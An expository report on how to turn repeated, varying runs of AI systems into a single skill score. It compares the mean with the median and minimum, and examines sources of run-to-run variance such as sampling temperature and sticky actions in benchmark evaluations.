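# Measuring a system's skill from repeated runs: the average score and its alternatives

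## Runs, scores and the definition of skill as an average

Tests of artificial intelligence systems usually produce a number, which buyers and developers use to compare systems. A chess program gets a rating, and a coding agent (an AI model that writes and runs software on its own) gets a percentage of tasks completed. For most current systems, the number varies between runs. The same model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, even though nothing about the model has changed. One score is therefore a single draw from a distribution of possible scores, some more probable than others. Stating the system's skill as one number requires a rule that turns this distribution into a number. Such a rule is called a summary, and examples include the average, the median (the middle value) and the minimum.

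In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) defined skill as the average score over all possible repetitions of a test, and remarked in passing that the median or the minimum could be used instead. The choice among these can change how systems rank against each other.

### Tasks, situations and runs

In a ten-question arithmetic quiz, software draws each addition problem at random and gives one point for a right answer. The next problem has one more digit after a right answer and one fewer after a wrong answer. The *task* is the source of the problems together with the rule for scoring the answers. A single problem, such as 38 + 57, is a *situation*. The answer 95 is a response, and the point it earns is a score. A *run* is one complete pass through the quiz. A program might total 8 on its first run and 6 on its second because the second run had harder problems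 or because the program chooses its answers partly by chance.

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software teams from the AI company Anthropic, uses slightly different terms. It defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and calls each attempt at the task a "trial" and the logic that scores the attempt a "grader". A trial is what this report calls a run. Anthropic also points out that a test of an "agent" tests the model and its harness working together. The harness is the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its actions. In this report, "system" covers both the model and the harness.

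A situation can be as small as a single step in a game. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests systems on turn-based games without telling them the rules or the goal. The system sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, takes one action, and sees the next grid. Each grid is a situation, and a run through one game is a long sequence of situations in which every action affects what comes next.

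### The evaluation phase

Chollet's paper is mainly about intelligence, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. His definition of intelligence still depends on a definition of skill, which he bases on an idealised test that he calls the evaluation phase.

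A task in his formalism has a state, a function that generates situations from the state, a function that scores responses, and a function that updates the state after each response. The object under test is a "skill program", which turns situations into responses and may keep a working memory. The phase starts from an initial task state, which may itself be random (a freshly generated level of a game, for instance), and from an initial memory. It then goes through these steps:

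1. The task generates a situation from its current state.
2. The program produces a response and, if it has a working memory, updates it.
3. The scoring function assigns a number to the response. During training this step also yields feedback from which a learner can improve; the evaluation phase discards the feedback.
4. The task updates its own state on the basis of the response.

The cycle repeats until the situation generator ends it. In the arithmetic quiz, the state is the number of questions so far and the current number of digits. Step 4 raises or lowers the number of digits, and the generator stops after the tenth question.

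Two definitions follow. The *evaluation result* is the "sum of the scalar scores obtained by a fixed skill program" in one specific evaluation phase, that is, in one run. Chollet notes that this quantity may be random, because the program, the situation generator, the task update and the initial state may all involve chance. *Skill* is the "probabilistic average of evaluation results over all possible evaluation phase instances". If a run contains N situations with scores s₁ to s_N, and R is the evaluation result, then

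R = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N

skill = E[R] = the sum, over every possible value r, of r × P(R = r)

where P(R = r) is the probability that a run ends with the total r. Another name for this quantity is the expected score. Chollet also puts it a second way, as the average one would get after running the evaluation phase infinitely many times. By the law of large numbers the two descriptions agree, but nobody can carry out the second, and a real tester only ever has an estimate.

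Chollet follows the definition with the remark that "other distributional reduction functions" could be used instead of the average, "such as median or minimum". He gives no argument for the average alongside the definition, though there are arguments for it. The definition sums the scores within each run and then averages the totals across runs, and the remark allows only the average to be replaced. Whichever summary the tester uses, a program can still make up for a bad answer with a good one later in the same run.

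### Skill belongs to a frozen program

Chollet separates the learner, which he calls the intelligent system, from the skill program it produces. For example, a procedure for training neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the network it produces after training on one game is a skill program. During training, the learner generates a new program at every step and revises itself in response to feedback. During evaluation, a single fixed program responds to the situations without the learner, and skill is a property of that program. The same learner, trained twice, can therefore produce two programs of different skill. Two very unequal learners can also produce equally skilled programs, one after an hour of practice and the other after the equivalent of centuries.

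A frozen skill program can still use its working memory to adjust to what happened earlier in the same run, and Chollet counts the ability to handle new situations within the task as part of what the program contains. He concedes, however, that a child taking a school test or an IQ test is not in an evaluation phase in his sense, because the whole learner is present and keeps learning. In his formalism, such a test is a series of training situations with blank feedback.

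A present-day language model fits the frozen picture fairly well if every run starts from the same state. Its internal parameters normally stay the same during a test, and the text that accumulates as it works can count as its working memory. But if an agent carries its notes over from one run to the next, the second run tests a different program from the first, and the average of the two scores doesn't measure the skill of either program.

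*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of coding agents, gave each agent eight hours to make a scientific program run faster. The agent could call a public test as often as it liked. A separate verifier then timed the final submission on private inputs, and the score was the fraction of the original running time saved, so a correct program twice as fast earned 0.5. When the researchers scored the same submissions again, an agent's overall score moved by about 1.5 percentage points. When two of the agents repeated the whole job, their overall scores varied more, with standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. The smaller figure comes from measuring fixed programs repeatedly, and the larger ones come from agents that write a new program each time. It is legitimate to measure either the program or the agent, but "the skill" has no definite value until the tester says which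 of them stays fixed from run to run.

### Totals and the length of a run

The evaluation result is a sum, so it grows with the number of situations. If a program answers any addition problem correctly with probability 0.8, its expected score is 8 on a quiz of ten questions and 40 on a quiz of fifty, but its expected average score per situation is 0.8 on both. When every run of a task has the same length, the total and the average rank programs in the same order, because they differ only by a constant factor.

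The average score is harder to interpret when the length of a run depends on the system's responses. Suppose a game awards one point for each level cleared and ends at the first failure. A program that clears any level with probability 0.9 averages 9 points, and one that clears any level with probability 0.95 averages 19. The average score more than doubles while the success rate per level rises by only five percentage points, because the better program plays for longer. Whether that should count depends on whether the task is meant to test staying in the game. The "average per level" is also ambiguous. Pooling all the levels attempted over many runs of the weaker program gives a success rate of about 0.9. Calculating the fraction cleared in each run and then averaging those fractions gives about 0.74, because every run contains one failure and short runs count as much as long ones.

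*ARC-AGI-3* measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs, and the levels of a game differ greatly in length. In one game, the first level takes fewer than five actions and the sixth takes about 50. A player who is ten per cent less efficient on the sixth level uses about five extra actions, which is more than the entire first level takes. A total for the game would therefore mostly reflect the longest levels, so *ARC-AGI-3* compares each level separately with a human baseline and then averages the level scores, giving more weight to the later, harder levels.

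Chollet's definition keeps the plain sum, which causes no problem within a single task because every program is scored on the same scale. If scores were summed across tasks, a game worth thousands of points would far outweigh a quiz worth ten. Chollet handles this outside the definition of skill, with a function that assigns a value to each level of skill at each task. Whoever sets up the measurement chooses these values to be comparable between tasks, whatever the scale of the original scores.

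### Three systems, three winners

Let three systems attempt the same task, and let the probabilities of all their possible scores be known exactly.

| System | Possible scores and probabilities | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 (0.25), 60 (0.5), 65 (0.25) | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| B | 0 (0.3), 100 (0.7) | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 50 (0.9), 300 (0.1) | 75 | 50 | 50 |

The mean weights each score by its probability, which for system C gives 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 300 = 75. The median is the score with at least half the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. System B scores 100 in seven runs out of ten, so its median is 100 despite the runs that score zero. The minimum is the lowest score with nonzero probability.

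C has the highest mean, B the highest median and A the highest minimum. Each system also comes second on one of the other two summaries and last on the other. Further testing would not resolve the disagreement, because it comes entirely from the choice of summary and the example contains no uncertainty about the systems. If A and C each make one run, A gets the higher score nine times out of ten, although C's mean is 15 points higher.

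Chollet also defines a *sufficient skill threshold*, a "subjective threshold of skill associated with a task", above which a program counts as solving the task. The threshold is a property of the task rather than of any program, and it is subjective because somebody has to decide how much skill is enough. He finds it more useful in most cases than optimal skill, the most that the best possible program could achieve, because people who apply AI usually want adequate performance for as few resources as possible. The version of his intelligence measure that uses the threshold counts only courses of training that end in a program of sufficient skill, and weights each by its probability. A learner that reaches the threshold only some of the time therefore receives a lower value.

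The threshold applies to skill, which is an average over runs. If the threshold is 65, system A, with its mean of 60, does not solve the task. B and C do, even though B scores zero in three runs out of ten and C scores 50 in nine out of ten. If Chollet had defined skill as the median score, only B would solve the task, and if he had used the minimum, none of the three would. Requiring individual runs to reach 65 is a separate criterion, and whether it is appropriate depends on what the system is for.

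These reversals also occur in real results. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) had 15 AI models run a simulated export shop ten times each, with $80,000 of starting capital. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average final net worth, about $188,000, but it lost money in one of its ten runs. Four models with lower averages, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about $169,000, didn't lose money in any run. All four therefore rank above Gemini 3.1 Pro when models are compared by their worst observed run.

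Benchmark designers have chosen different ways to score models, sometimes changing from one version of a benchmark to the next. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models manage a simulated vending machine and reported the mean and minimum of each model's final net worth over five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest mean, $2,218. A human participant had the highest minimum, $844 against Claude's $476, but Backlund and Petersson point out that the human played only once and so had fewer chances of a bad result. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the successor benchmark has a single headline score, the final money balance averaged over five runs. Liu and colleagues scored a single run of each task in version 1.1 of *Accelerate Bench*, and they warn that one run cannot rank agents whose scores are only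 a few points apart. In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had models manage a simulated software company for 500 days and ran each model three times. Their most prominent figure plots each model's best run, and three models end above their starting cash. A second figure shows all the runs, and in it even the strongest models do not make a profit consistently.

Software for running such tests now lets users choose how to combine repeated scores. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can repeat every test item several times and combine the scores into one. It takes the mean by default, as UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* explains, and the built-in alternatives include the median, the most common score and the maximum. The minimum is not built in, though users can add their own rules. For pass/fail tests, Inspect offers a measure similar to the minimum,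 the probability that all of a given number of attempts succeed.

### Scores of pass or fail

Many tasks allow only two results. For example, a run that repairs a program scores 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. Let p be the success probability, the probability that a run scores 1. The expected score is then 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p.

The other summaries are almost always 0 or 1. The median is 1 if p is greater than one half and 0 if it is less. At exactly one half, any value from 0 to 1 is a median, and the usual convention is to report 0.5. The minimum is 1 only if p is 1, since any chance of failure makes 0 a possible score. The maximum is 1 whenever p is above 0.

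| Success probability p | Mean | Median | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These are the true minimum and maximum over all possible outcomes, regardless of how many runs the tester makes. The worst and best observed scores do depend on the number of runs, and with only a handful they may differ from the true values. For example, a system with p = 0.99 has a true minimum of 0, but it passes ten independent runs in a row about nine times out of ten, and the lowest observed score is then 1.

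On a single pass/fail task, the median score shows whether a system usually succeeds, the minimum shows whether it can fail, and the maximum shows whether it can succeed. If the success rate rises from 51 to 99 per cent, the mean rises too, but the other three measures do not change.

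## The case for the expected score

Chollet's definition restates an older one. Psychologists, chess organisers and other theorists of machine intelligence all had scores that varied between repetitions, and all settled on the mean over repetitions as the quantity to estimate. Their agreement is weak evidence for the mean because they took it from the same theory of probability, so their reasons and their critics' objections are more useful.

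### The same mean in four settings

Classical test theory, a statistical theory of psychological tests, calls the mean a *true score*. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick gave the theory its standard form in *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968). If X is the score a person gets on one administration of a test, then

true score = E[X]

error = X − E[X]

The errors therefore average zero. The psychologist Borsboom (2017), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, traces this idea to astronomy. Astronomers who measured a planet's position several times got slightly different values, and they assumed that many small disturbances pushed the readings one way as often as the other. If so, the mean of the readings approaches the planet's actual position. The assumption is false if, for instance, a misaligned telescope shifts every reading in the same direction. Lord and Novick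 instead made zero average error true by definition, so any constant bias in a psychological test is part of the true score.

Chess ratings use the same quantity. A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. In the rating system of the physicist Arpad Elo, a player's *expected score* against a given opponent is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. The system predicts this number from the difference d between the two ratings. In its common modern form the prediction is

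expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a player rated 200 points above an opponent should average about 0.76 points a game. After each game the rating moves up or down in proportion to the actual score minus the expected one. Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5, whether they draw every game or each win half of them. The number also depends on the opponent, which Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, treat as a general feature of expected performance among other agents.

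In artificial intelligence, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined *universal intelligence* as an average over tasks as well as over runs. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, writes the general formula behind it as

average performance = the sum, over all tasks μ, of p(μ) × E[R(π, μ)]

where π is the system, R(π, μ) is its result on the task μ, and p(μ) is the weight of that task. Legg and Hutter's version sets p(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the task. Each extra bit halves the weight. Hernández-Orallo objects that a few very simple tasks then count for too much, and that program lengths depend on the machine that runs the programs, so that a suitable choice of machine can lead to almost any measure of performance. His objection concerns the weights. He keeps the inner term, E[R], which is the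 expected score on one task and the same thing as Chollet's skill.

### Resetting Mr Brown

This definition fits people badly. Someone who takes the same test a hundred times learns, gets tired and remembers earlier answers, so the hundredth score does not come from the same distribution as the first. Lord and Novick addressed this problem with a thought experiment by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, which Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002) examine in *Functional Thought Experiments*. An interviewer asks a Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, then "washes his brains", to make the answers independent, and asks him again. Mr Brown is undecided, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. Over many repetitions the proportion of yes answers settles at a fixed number, which is his true score. William Rozeboom suggested a variant in which the interviewer makes many copies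 of each person and tests every copy.

Borsboom adds that Mr Brown would need a time machine, as well as a clean memory, to repeat the test at the same moment. Psychologists also use true scores to measure change, by subtracting a person's true score at one time from the true score at a later time, so each true score has to refer to a single moment.

A tester can do all this with a frozen program on an ordinary computer. The tester loads the same parameters, clears the working memory, restores the starting state and runs the test again, or starts a hundred copies at once as in Rozeboom's variant. But Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, notes that testers can't reinitialise animals or some AI systems, so earlier trials influence later ones. Even for a program that resets perfectly, the infinite series of runs remains imaginary. Borsboom and colleagues regard this as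 normal in applied statistics. They think truly independent repetitions don't exist anywhere, but that it would be hair-splitting to object to this for something like throwing dice.

Resetting does not solve one of Borsboom's problems, which is deciding what should vary between repetitions. If nothing varies, it is unclear why Mr Brown's answers differ. If everything may vary, he could be answering under water or have gone deaf. If only some things vary, someone has to choose which, and the true score depends on that choice. A tester of programs has to make this choice too. An arithmetic quiz can generate new problems for every run, or it can repeat the same ten problems and let only the program's own random choices vary. A program may well have different expected scores on the two. Chollet's formalism makes the choice explicit, because a task's definition includes how it generates its situations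 and its starting state. Changing what varies therefore produces a different task, with its own skill value.

### A score that belongs to the test

Borsboom objects to the true score mainly because it belongs to the test and need not correspond to anything in the person. Any procedure that produces a number has a true score, however senseless it is. His example is a questionnaire with three items: whether the person would like to be a military leader, a small calculation, and whether the person is over six feet tall. The examiner adds up the answers and multiplies the sum by the number of letters in the person's name. Every person has a definite true score on this test, and the test would probably be highly reliable, because true scores would differ between people far more than one person's score would vary by chance.

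A person has a separate true score on each of two intelligence tests, by definition. The two numbers may agree, but the theory cannot express the idea that both tests measure the same thing. Borsboom compares this with operationalism, the doctrine that a scientific concept means no more than the operations that measure it. A true score can also differ from the correct value. If a diagnostic test reports 1 for Alzheimer's disease and 0 for its absence, and detects 80 per cent of the patients who have it, a patient with the disease has a true score of 0.8, even though the correct value is 1.

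Mattos, Ruud and colleagues (2021) make the same complaint in computer science in *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison*. Under classical test theory, they explain, each optimization algorithm has a true probability of solving each benchmark problem, and experiments measure that probability with error. They object that this mixes up the algorithm's performance with the choice of problems in the benchmark. When they estimated the difficulty of the problems separately, they found that most problems in one well-known collection were hard for the algorithms they studied, while many in another were too easy. An average success rate on either collection therefore reflects the choice of problems as well as the quality of the algorithms.

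Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, made this charge against psychologists in general, and the journal *Psychometrika* printed several replies alongside. Michael Kane agreed that a true score depends on the measuring procedure but saw no harm in it. He wrote that psychologists use true scores mainly to work out how precise a test is, and then examine separately how the true score relates to what they want to know. Borsboom preferred models in which an unobserved trait produces the answers, but Klaas Sijtsma replied that the estimated traits are also summaries of the data. Willem Heiser argued that once the items of a test form a homogeneous set, different ways of calculating a person's score are nearly equivalent for research purposes.

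Borsboom agreed with much of what Kane and Sijtsma had written, "as long as everybody knows what they are doing", but he thought many psychologists did not. He has also helped defend the simplest score, the sum over the items. In *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy*, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom write that different methods of constructing a test often lead to similar results.

Kane's reply also works for Chollet's definition. Chollet defines skill only in relation to a task, so a new task brings a new skill value. Objecting that the value changes with the task therefore doesn't refute the statement that a program averages 7 points on a particular quiz. The claim that the program is good at arithmetic goes further and needs evidence from outside the quiz.

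### From the mean to the total

A buyer still needs a reason to prefer the system with the higher mean. The most direct argument has five premises.

1. The buyer will use the system many times.
2. The situations in use have the same distribution as those in the test, and the uses are independent of one another.
3. The buyer cares about the total score over all uses.
4. Equal differences in score have equal value, so that going from 10 to 20 is worth as much as going from 80 to 90.
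5. The mean is finite.

The law of large numbers connects these premises to the conclusion. Let R₁ to Rₙ be the results of n uses, and let m be the expected score. For any positive margin, the probability that the average (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/n differs from m by more than that margin goes to zero as n grows. Suppose two systems have different expected scores, and choose a margin smaller than half the gap between them. After enough uses, each system's average almost certainly lies within that margin of its expected score. The system with the higher expected score then has the higher average, and so the higher total. By the third and fourth premises, it is worth more to the buyer.

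Systems A and C from the earlier table illustrate how this happens. A usually wins a single run, but C has the higher mean, 75 against 60, because it scores 300 instead of 50 in one run out of ten. Over ten uses, C has the higher total if it scores 300 at least once, which happens about 65 per cent of the time. Over a hundred uses, C has the higher total about 98 per cent of the time. The gap between the expected totals grows in proportion to the number of uses, while the typical chance variation in the totals grows only with the square root of that number.

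### Testing the premises

The law of large numbers doesn't help a buyer who will use the system only once, and that buyer has a nine in ten chance of doing better with A than with C. The number of uses can also depend on whose uses are counted. If a company sells C to a thousand customers who each run it once, the company's total will be close to the expected 75,000, but about nine hundred of the customers will score 50 and would have done better with A. Decision theorists use expected utility theory to argue for averaging even in one-off choices, but the theory averages the value of each result to the person choosing, which need not be proportional to the score.

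The second premise is the hardest to satisfy for systems that people use for many purposes. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) say in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* that evidence is lacking for the assumption that performance on a limited number of tasks directly reflects performance across a practically infinite range of them. Their example is BIG-Bench, which has more than 200 tasks. Some concern biology or medicine, but Wang and colleagues consider them insufficient for judging a general medical assistant, which could face so many different situations.

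A test that contains the right kinds of problem, but in different proportions from actual use, can reverse the ranking of two programs. Suppose program D solves 90 per cent of two-digit additions and 50 per cent of four-digit ones, while program E solves 70 and 65 per cent. On a test with equal numbers of both, D averages 0.70 and E 0.675. If nine out of ten additions in actual use are four-digit and the rest two-digit, D averages 0.54 and E 0.655.

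Independence can fail even if the distribution is right. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a hidden fault makes every use of a system score 0, and that without the fault every use scores 100. Before anyone knows whether the fault is present, each use has an expected score of 70. But the average over a year will be either 0 or 100, however many uses there are, because the fault affects every use or none.

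Whether the total matters depends on the buyer's circumstances. The model that did best on average in the simulated export shop of *Business Arena* also lost money in one run. An investor who finances hundreds of shops can offset such a loss with gains from the others. An owner with one shop and no reserves may have to close after a bad run and miss the later runs that would have raised the total. Other users don't add up scores at all. A mathematician who needs one correct proof may not mind twenty failed attempts, and an operator of dangerous machinery may care only about how often the score falls below a safe level.

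The fourth premise, about equal differences, is easy to overlook because a score already looks like a quantity. Suppose one system scores 1 or 100 with equal chance and another always scores 30. The first has the higher mean, 50.5 against 30. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts as one unit, the first system scores 0 or 2, with a mean of 1, and the second always scores about 1.48. The second system now has the higher mean, although the change of scale never alters which of two scores is higher.

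Which scale is right, if either, depends on how the scores will be used. Suppose they are speed-ups, meaning how many times faster a program runs after an AI agent has worked on it. One user might have 200 programs that each take an hour. The first agent leaves half of them unchanged and makes the other half a hundred times faster, for a total of 101 hours. The second makes them all thirty times faster, for a total of under seven hours. This user should average the fraction of time saved, as *Accelerate Bench* does, which gives the agents scores of 0.495 and about 0.967. Another user might keep all the programs running around the clock and count the finished calculations. That user should average the speed-ups themselves, and by that measure the first agent is better.

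This difficulty does not arise on a single pass/fail task. If failure is worth a and success is worth b, the mean value of a run is a + (b − a)p, where p is the probability of success. The system with the higher p therefore has the higher mean on any scale where b is greater than a.

A game in which the prize doubles at every step can violate the fifth premise. Suppose a system scores 2ⁿ points with probability 2^(−n), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that it gets 2 points half the time, 4 points a quarter of the time and 8 points an eighth of the time. Each possible score adds 2ⁿ × 2^(−n) = 1 to the mean, and there are infinitely many possible scores, so the mean is infinite. Yet three quarters of runs score 4 points or fewer. The average over a series of runs never settles, and tends to rise by about one point each time the number of runs doubles. A second system that always scores twice as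 many points is plainly better, but its mean is also infinite, so comparing the means doesn't show which system is better.

Real tests avoid infinite scores by having a maximum, but the maximum can then determine the mean. If the doubling game stops at 2²⁰ points, about a million, the expected score is 21. If it stops at 2⁴⁰, the expected score is 41, though only about one run in a million would score differently under the two limits. Hernández-Orallo keeps all results between 0 and 1 and gives a score of 0 to a system that never finishes, so his expected scores are always finite. But in his formalism, the expected number of computing steps is infinite if there is any chance that a step never finishes, even for a system that finishes quickly almost every time.

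### Adding stages and combining tasks

The mean has another advantage, which does not depend on the number of uses. If a job has two stages with scores X and Y, then E[X + Y] = E[X] + E[Y], whether or not the stages influence each other. Let each stage score 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. If the stages are independent, the total has this distribution:

| Total | Probability |
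|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| 10 | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

The mean of each stage is 4 and the mean of the total is 8. The median of each stage is 0, but the median of the total is 10. If instead the two stages always succeed or fail together, the total is 0 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4, so its mean is still 8 but its median is 0. The medians of the stages therefore don't determine the median of the whole job.

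No summary other than the mean adds up in this way. Suppose a summary meets three conditions: a score that never varies is its own summary, scores with the same distribution have the same summary, and the summary of a total is always the sum of the summaries of its parts. For example, six stages could each be assigned a different number on a fair die, with one roll deciding which stage scores 1 while the others score 0. The total is always 1, so the six summaries must add up to 1. The stages have the same distribution, so each summary must be 1/6, which is the mean. The median and minimum of each stage's score are 0 and the maximum is 1, so adding up any of these gives 0 or 6. If we also require that higher scores never lower the summary, the same reasoning shows that the summary must be the mean for every score with an upper and a lower limit.

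Additivity also makes it harmless for Chollet to sum scores within each run before averaging over runs. When all runs have the same length, averaging each situation's score over the runs and then summing gives the same number. If the median replaces the average, the two procedures can give different results.

Means of separate tasks combine just as easily. If a system has expected scores m₁ and m₂ on two tasks, and a user faces the first with probability w and the second otherwise, the user's expected score is w × m₁ + (1 − w) × m₂. The figures for programs D and E in actual use come from this formula. When the mix of tasks changes, the tester needs only new weights, not new runs. The overall median can't be calculated from the separate medians in this way, because a system with a median of 0 on one task and 10 on another can have a median of either 0 or 10 on an equal mix of the two.

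Hernández-Orallo uses the same property to break an average down by difficulty. In the C-test, an intelligence test he helped to develop, the problems ask for the next letter in a series such as a, d, g, j. The score is the sum of the fractions of correct answers at each level of difficulty, with equal weights or with more weight on the harder levels. He also plots the results of two imaginary systems with equal totals, one better at the easy problems and the other at the hard ones. The choice between them depends on the purpose of the test, and keeping the mean for each level lets users decide for themselves.

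Combining means across tasks makes sense only if the scores are comparable. Hernández-Orallo accepts averaging over repetitions of one task but warns that an average over different tasks may be meaningless, for example if one score is in game points and another is the number of correct translations. He proposes setting a level of acceptable performance for each task before combining the results, and accounting for the tasks' difficulty.

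Additivity also doesn't help when a job's score isn't the sum of its stages' scores. Suppose a job succeeds only when both of its stages succeed, and each stage succeeds with probability 0.4. The job then succeeds with probability 0.16 if the stages are independent, 0.4 if they always succeed or fail together, and 0 if the second never succeeds when the first does.

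## Where differences between runs come from

An expected score depends on what varies between runs. In a test of an AI agent, chance can affect the task's starting state and situations, the system's responses, rounding in the hardware's arithmetic, the reactions of tools and simulated users, and the grader's score.

Some of this chance variation is part of the skill that the tester wants to measure, and some comes from the measuring instrument. A workable rule for telling them apart is to ask whether the same variation would occur in actual use. Customers will phrase the same request differently, so a customer-service agent's skill has to cover that variation. The language model that graded the test won't be involved in actual use, so variation in its grading comes from the instrument. Chollet's list of what may be random comes close to this rule, because it leaves out the scoring function.

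### Starting states and situations

The Atari 2600 games in the Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used collection for testing AI, had no randomness. The console had no source of random numbers and every game started from the same state, so a given sequence of joystick movements always led to the same score. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested an algorithm that exploits this, called the Brute, which records the sequences it has tried and replays the best one with an occasional random change. In the game Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, about twice the 3,501 of DQN, a neural network that learns to react to the screen.

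Their remedy was "sticky actions". At every time step, the game has a 25 per cent chance of repeating the player's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With sticky actions, the Brute's average in Asterix fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. In Space Invaders, the Brute's average fell from 1,432 to 148 and DQN's barely changed. Machado and colleagues also considered randomising only the starting state, but the game would still be deterministic from then on, and algorithms like the Brute would still do well. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, made sticky actions the default. They usually lowered scores in Dopamine, but an agent named Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN with or without them.

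Handling this kind of randomness is part of the skill being measured. A game with sticky actions is a different task from the same game without them, and doing well requires reacting to the screen. The Brute's score of 6,909 points correctly measured a different skill, memorising a sequence of actions, which has little use outside the emulator.

Many current benchmarks present the same situations on every pass. The choice of questions then adds nothing to the differences between passes, though it still matters to anyone who wants to generalise to other questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population and splits the variance of a single score into two parts:

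variance of a score = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The first part exists because some questions are harder than others, and the second because the system may answer the same question differently each time. Repeating the questions reduces only the second part.

### The system's own sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one of them at random. A setting known as the *temperature*, T, controls the draw. If token i has probability pᵢ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

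pᵢ^(1/T) / (the sum of pⱼ^(1/T) over all tokens j)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the first token's probability rises to 0.69, and at a temperature of 2 it falls to 0.55. As the temperature approaches 0, this probability approaches 1, so "temperature 0" means always taking the most probable token, also called greedy decoding.

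Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents vary from one benchmark pass to the next. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, which has 500 tasks. In each task, the agent tries to fix a reported problem in a real software project, and automated tests check the repair. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperatures (0 and the one the model's developers recommend). They made ten passes with each of the twelve configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs.

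The best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The model DeepSWE-preview, run with the simple nano-agent harness at its recommended temperature of 1.0, averaged 31.4 per cent, with single passes ranging from 28.8 to 32.4 per cent. Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym harness averaged 23.9 per cent and ranged from 21.4 to 26.4 per cent. A developer who ran one pass before and one after a change that had no effect could easily report an improvement of two or three points.

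These spreads look modest because each pass's score is an average across 500 tasks. Even if every task were an independent coin flip, the standard deviation of that score would be only about 2.2 points. Results on single tasks can vary far more than the overall score. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one configuration of a coding agent five times, and the overall quality index had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. But of its 32 test cases, 15 passed formal verification every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

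Bjarnason and colleagues also located the first token at which two runs of the same task differ. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent at temperature 1.0, the median position was the fifth token, about 0.5 per cent of the way through the run. Each token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so a small difference can grow. In a task that required changing a component of the web framework Django, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens, and then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". In the first run, the model searched a single file and inserted its code in a place that broke the program's syntax. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

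They expect longer tasks to vary more for this reason, but leave testing this to future work. I think whether longer tasks vary more should depend on how the score arises.

One misplaced line of code can turn a pass into a fail, whereas a score collected over many steps averages out some of the chance variation. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that repeated answers vary less on MindEval, where each answer is a ten-turn therapy session, than on MT-Bench, and attributes the difference to averaging over the turns.

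Setting the temperature to 0 to remove this component can change the skill that the test measures. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent fell from 31.4 per cent at temperature 1.0 to 20.4 per cent at temperature 0, a far larger drop than the variation between passes could explain. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. The effect depends on the model. With the same harness, Devstral-2 scored 63.5 per cent at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8 per cent at 0.

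Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and shows that doing so can also raise the score. Suppose a model answers true/false questions with a single token, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions. Its expected score is 2/3. At temperature 0, it correctly answers every question where that probability exceeds 1/2, so its score is 3/4. The temperature is part of the program, so the two settings are two programs with different skills. A tester who wants to know how a product will perform should use the product's temperature.

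### Rounding and server load

In the SWE-Bench-Verified experiment, runs differed even at temperature 0, where the same input should always produce the same output. Qwen3-32B's scores with R2E-Gym still ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent, and with nano-agent their standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Greedy decoding delayed the first difference between two runs of DeepSWE-preview from the fifth token to the 56th, but did not prevent it.

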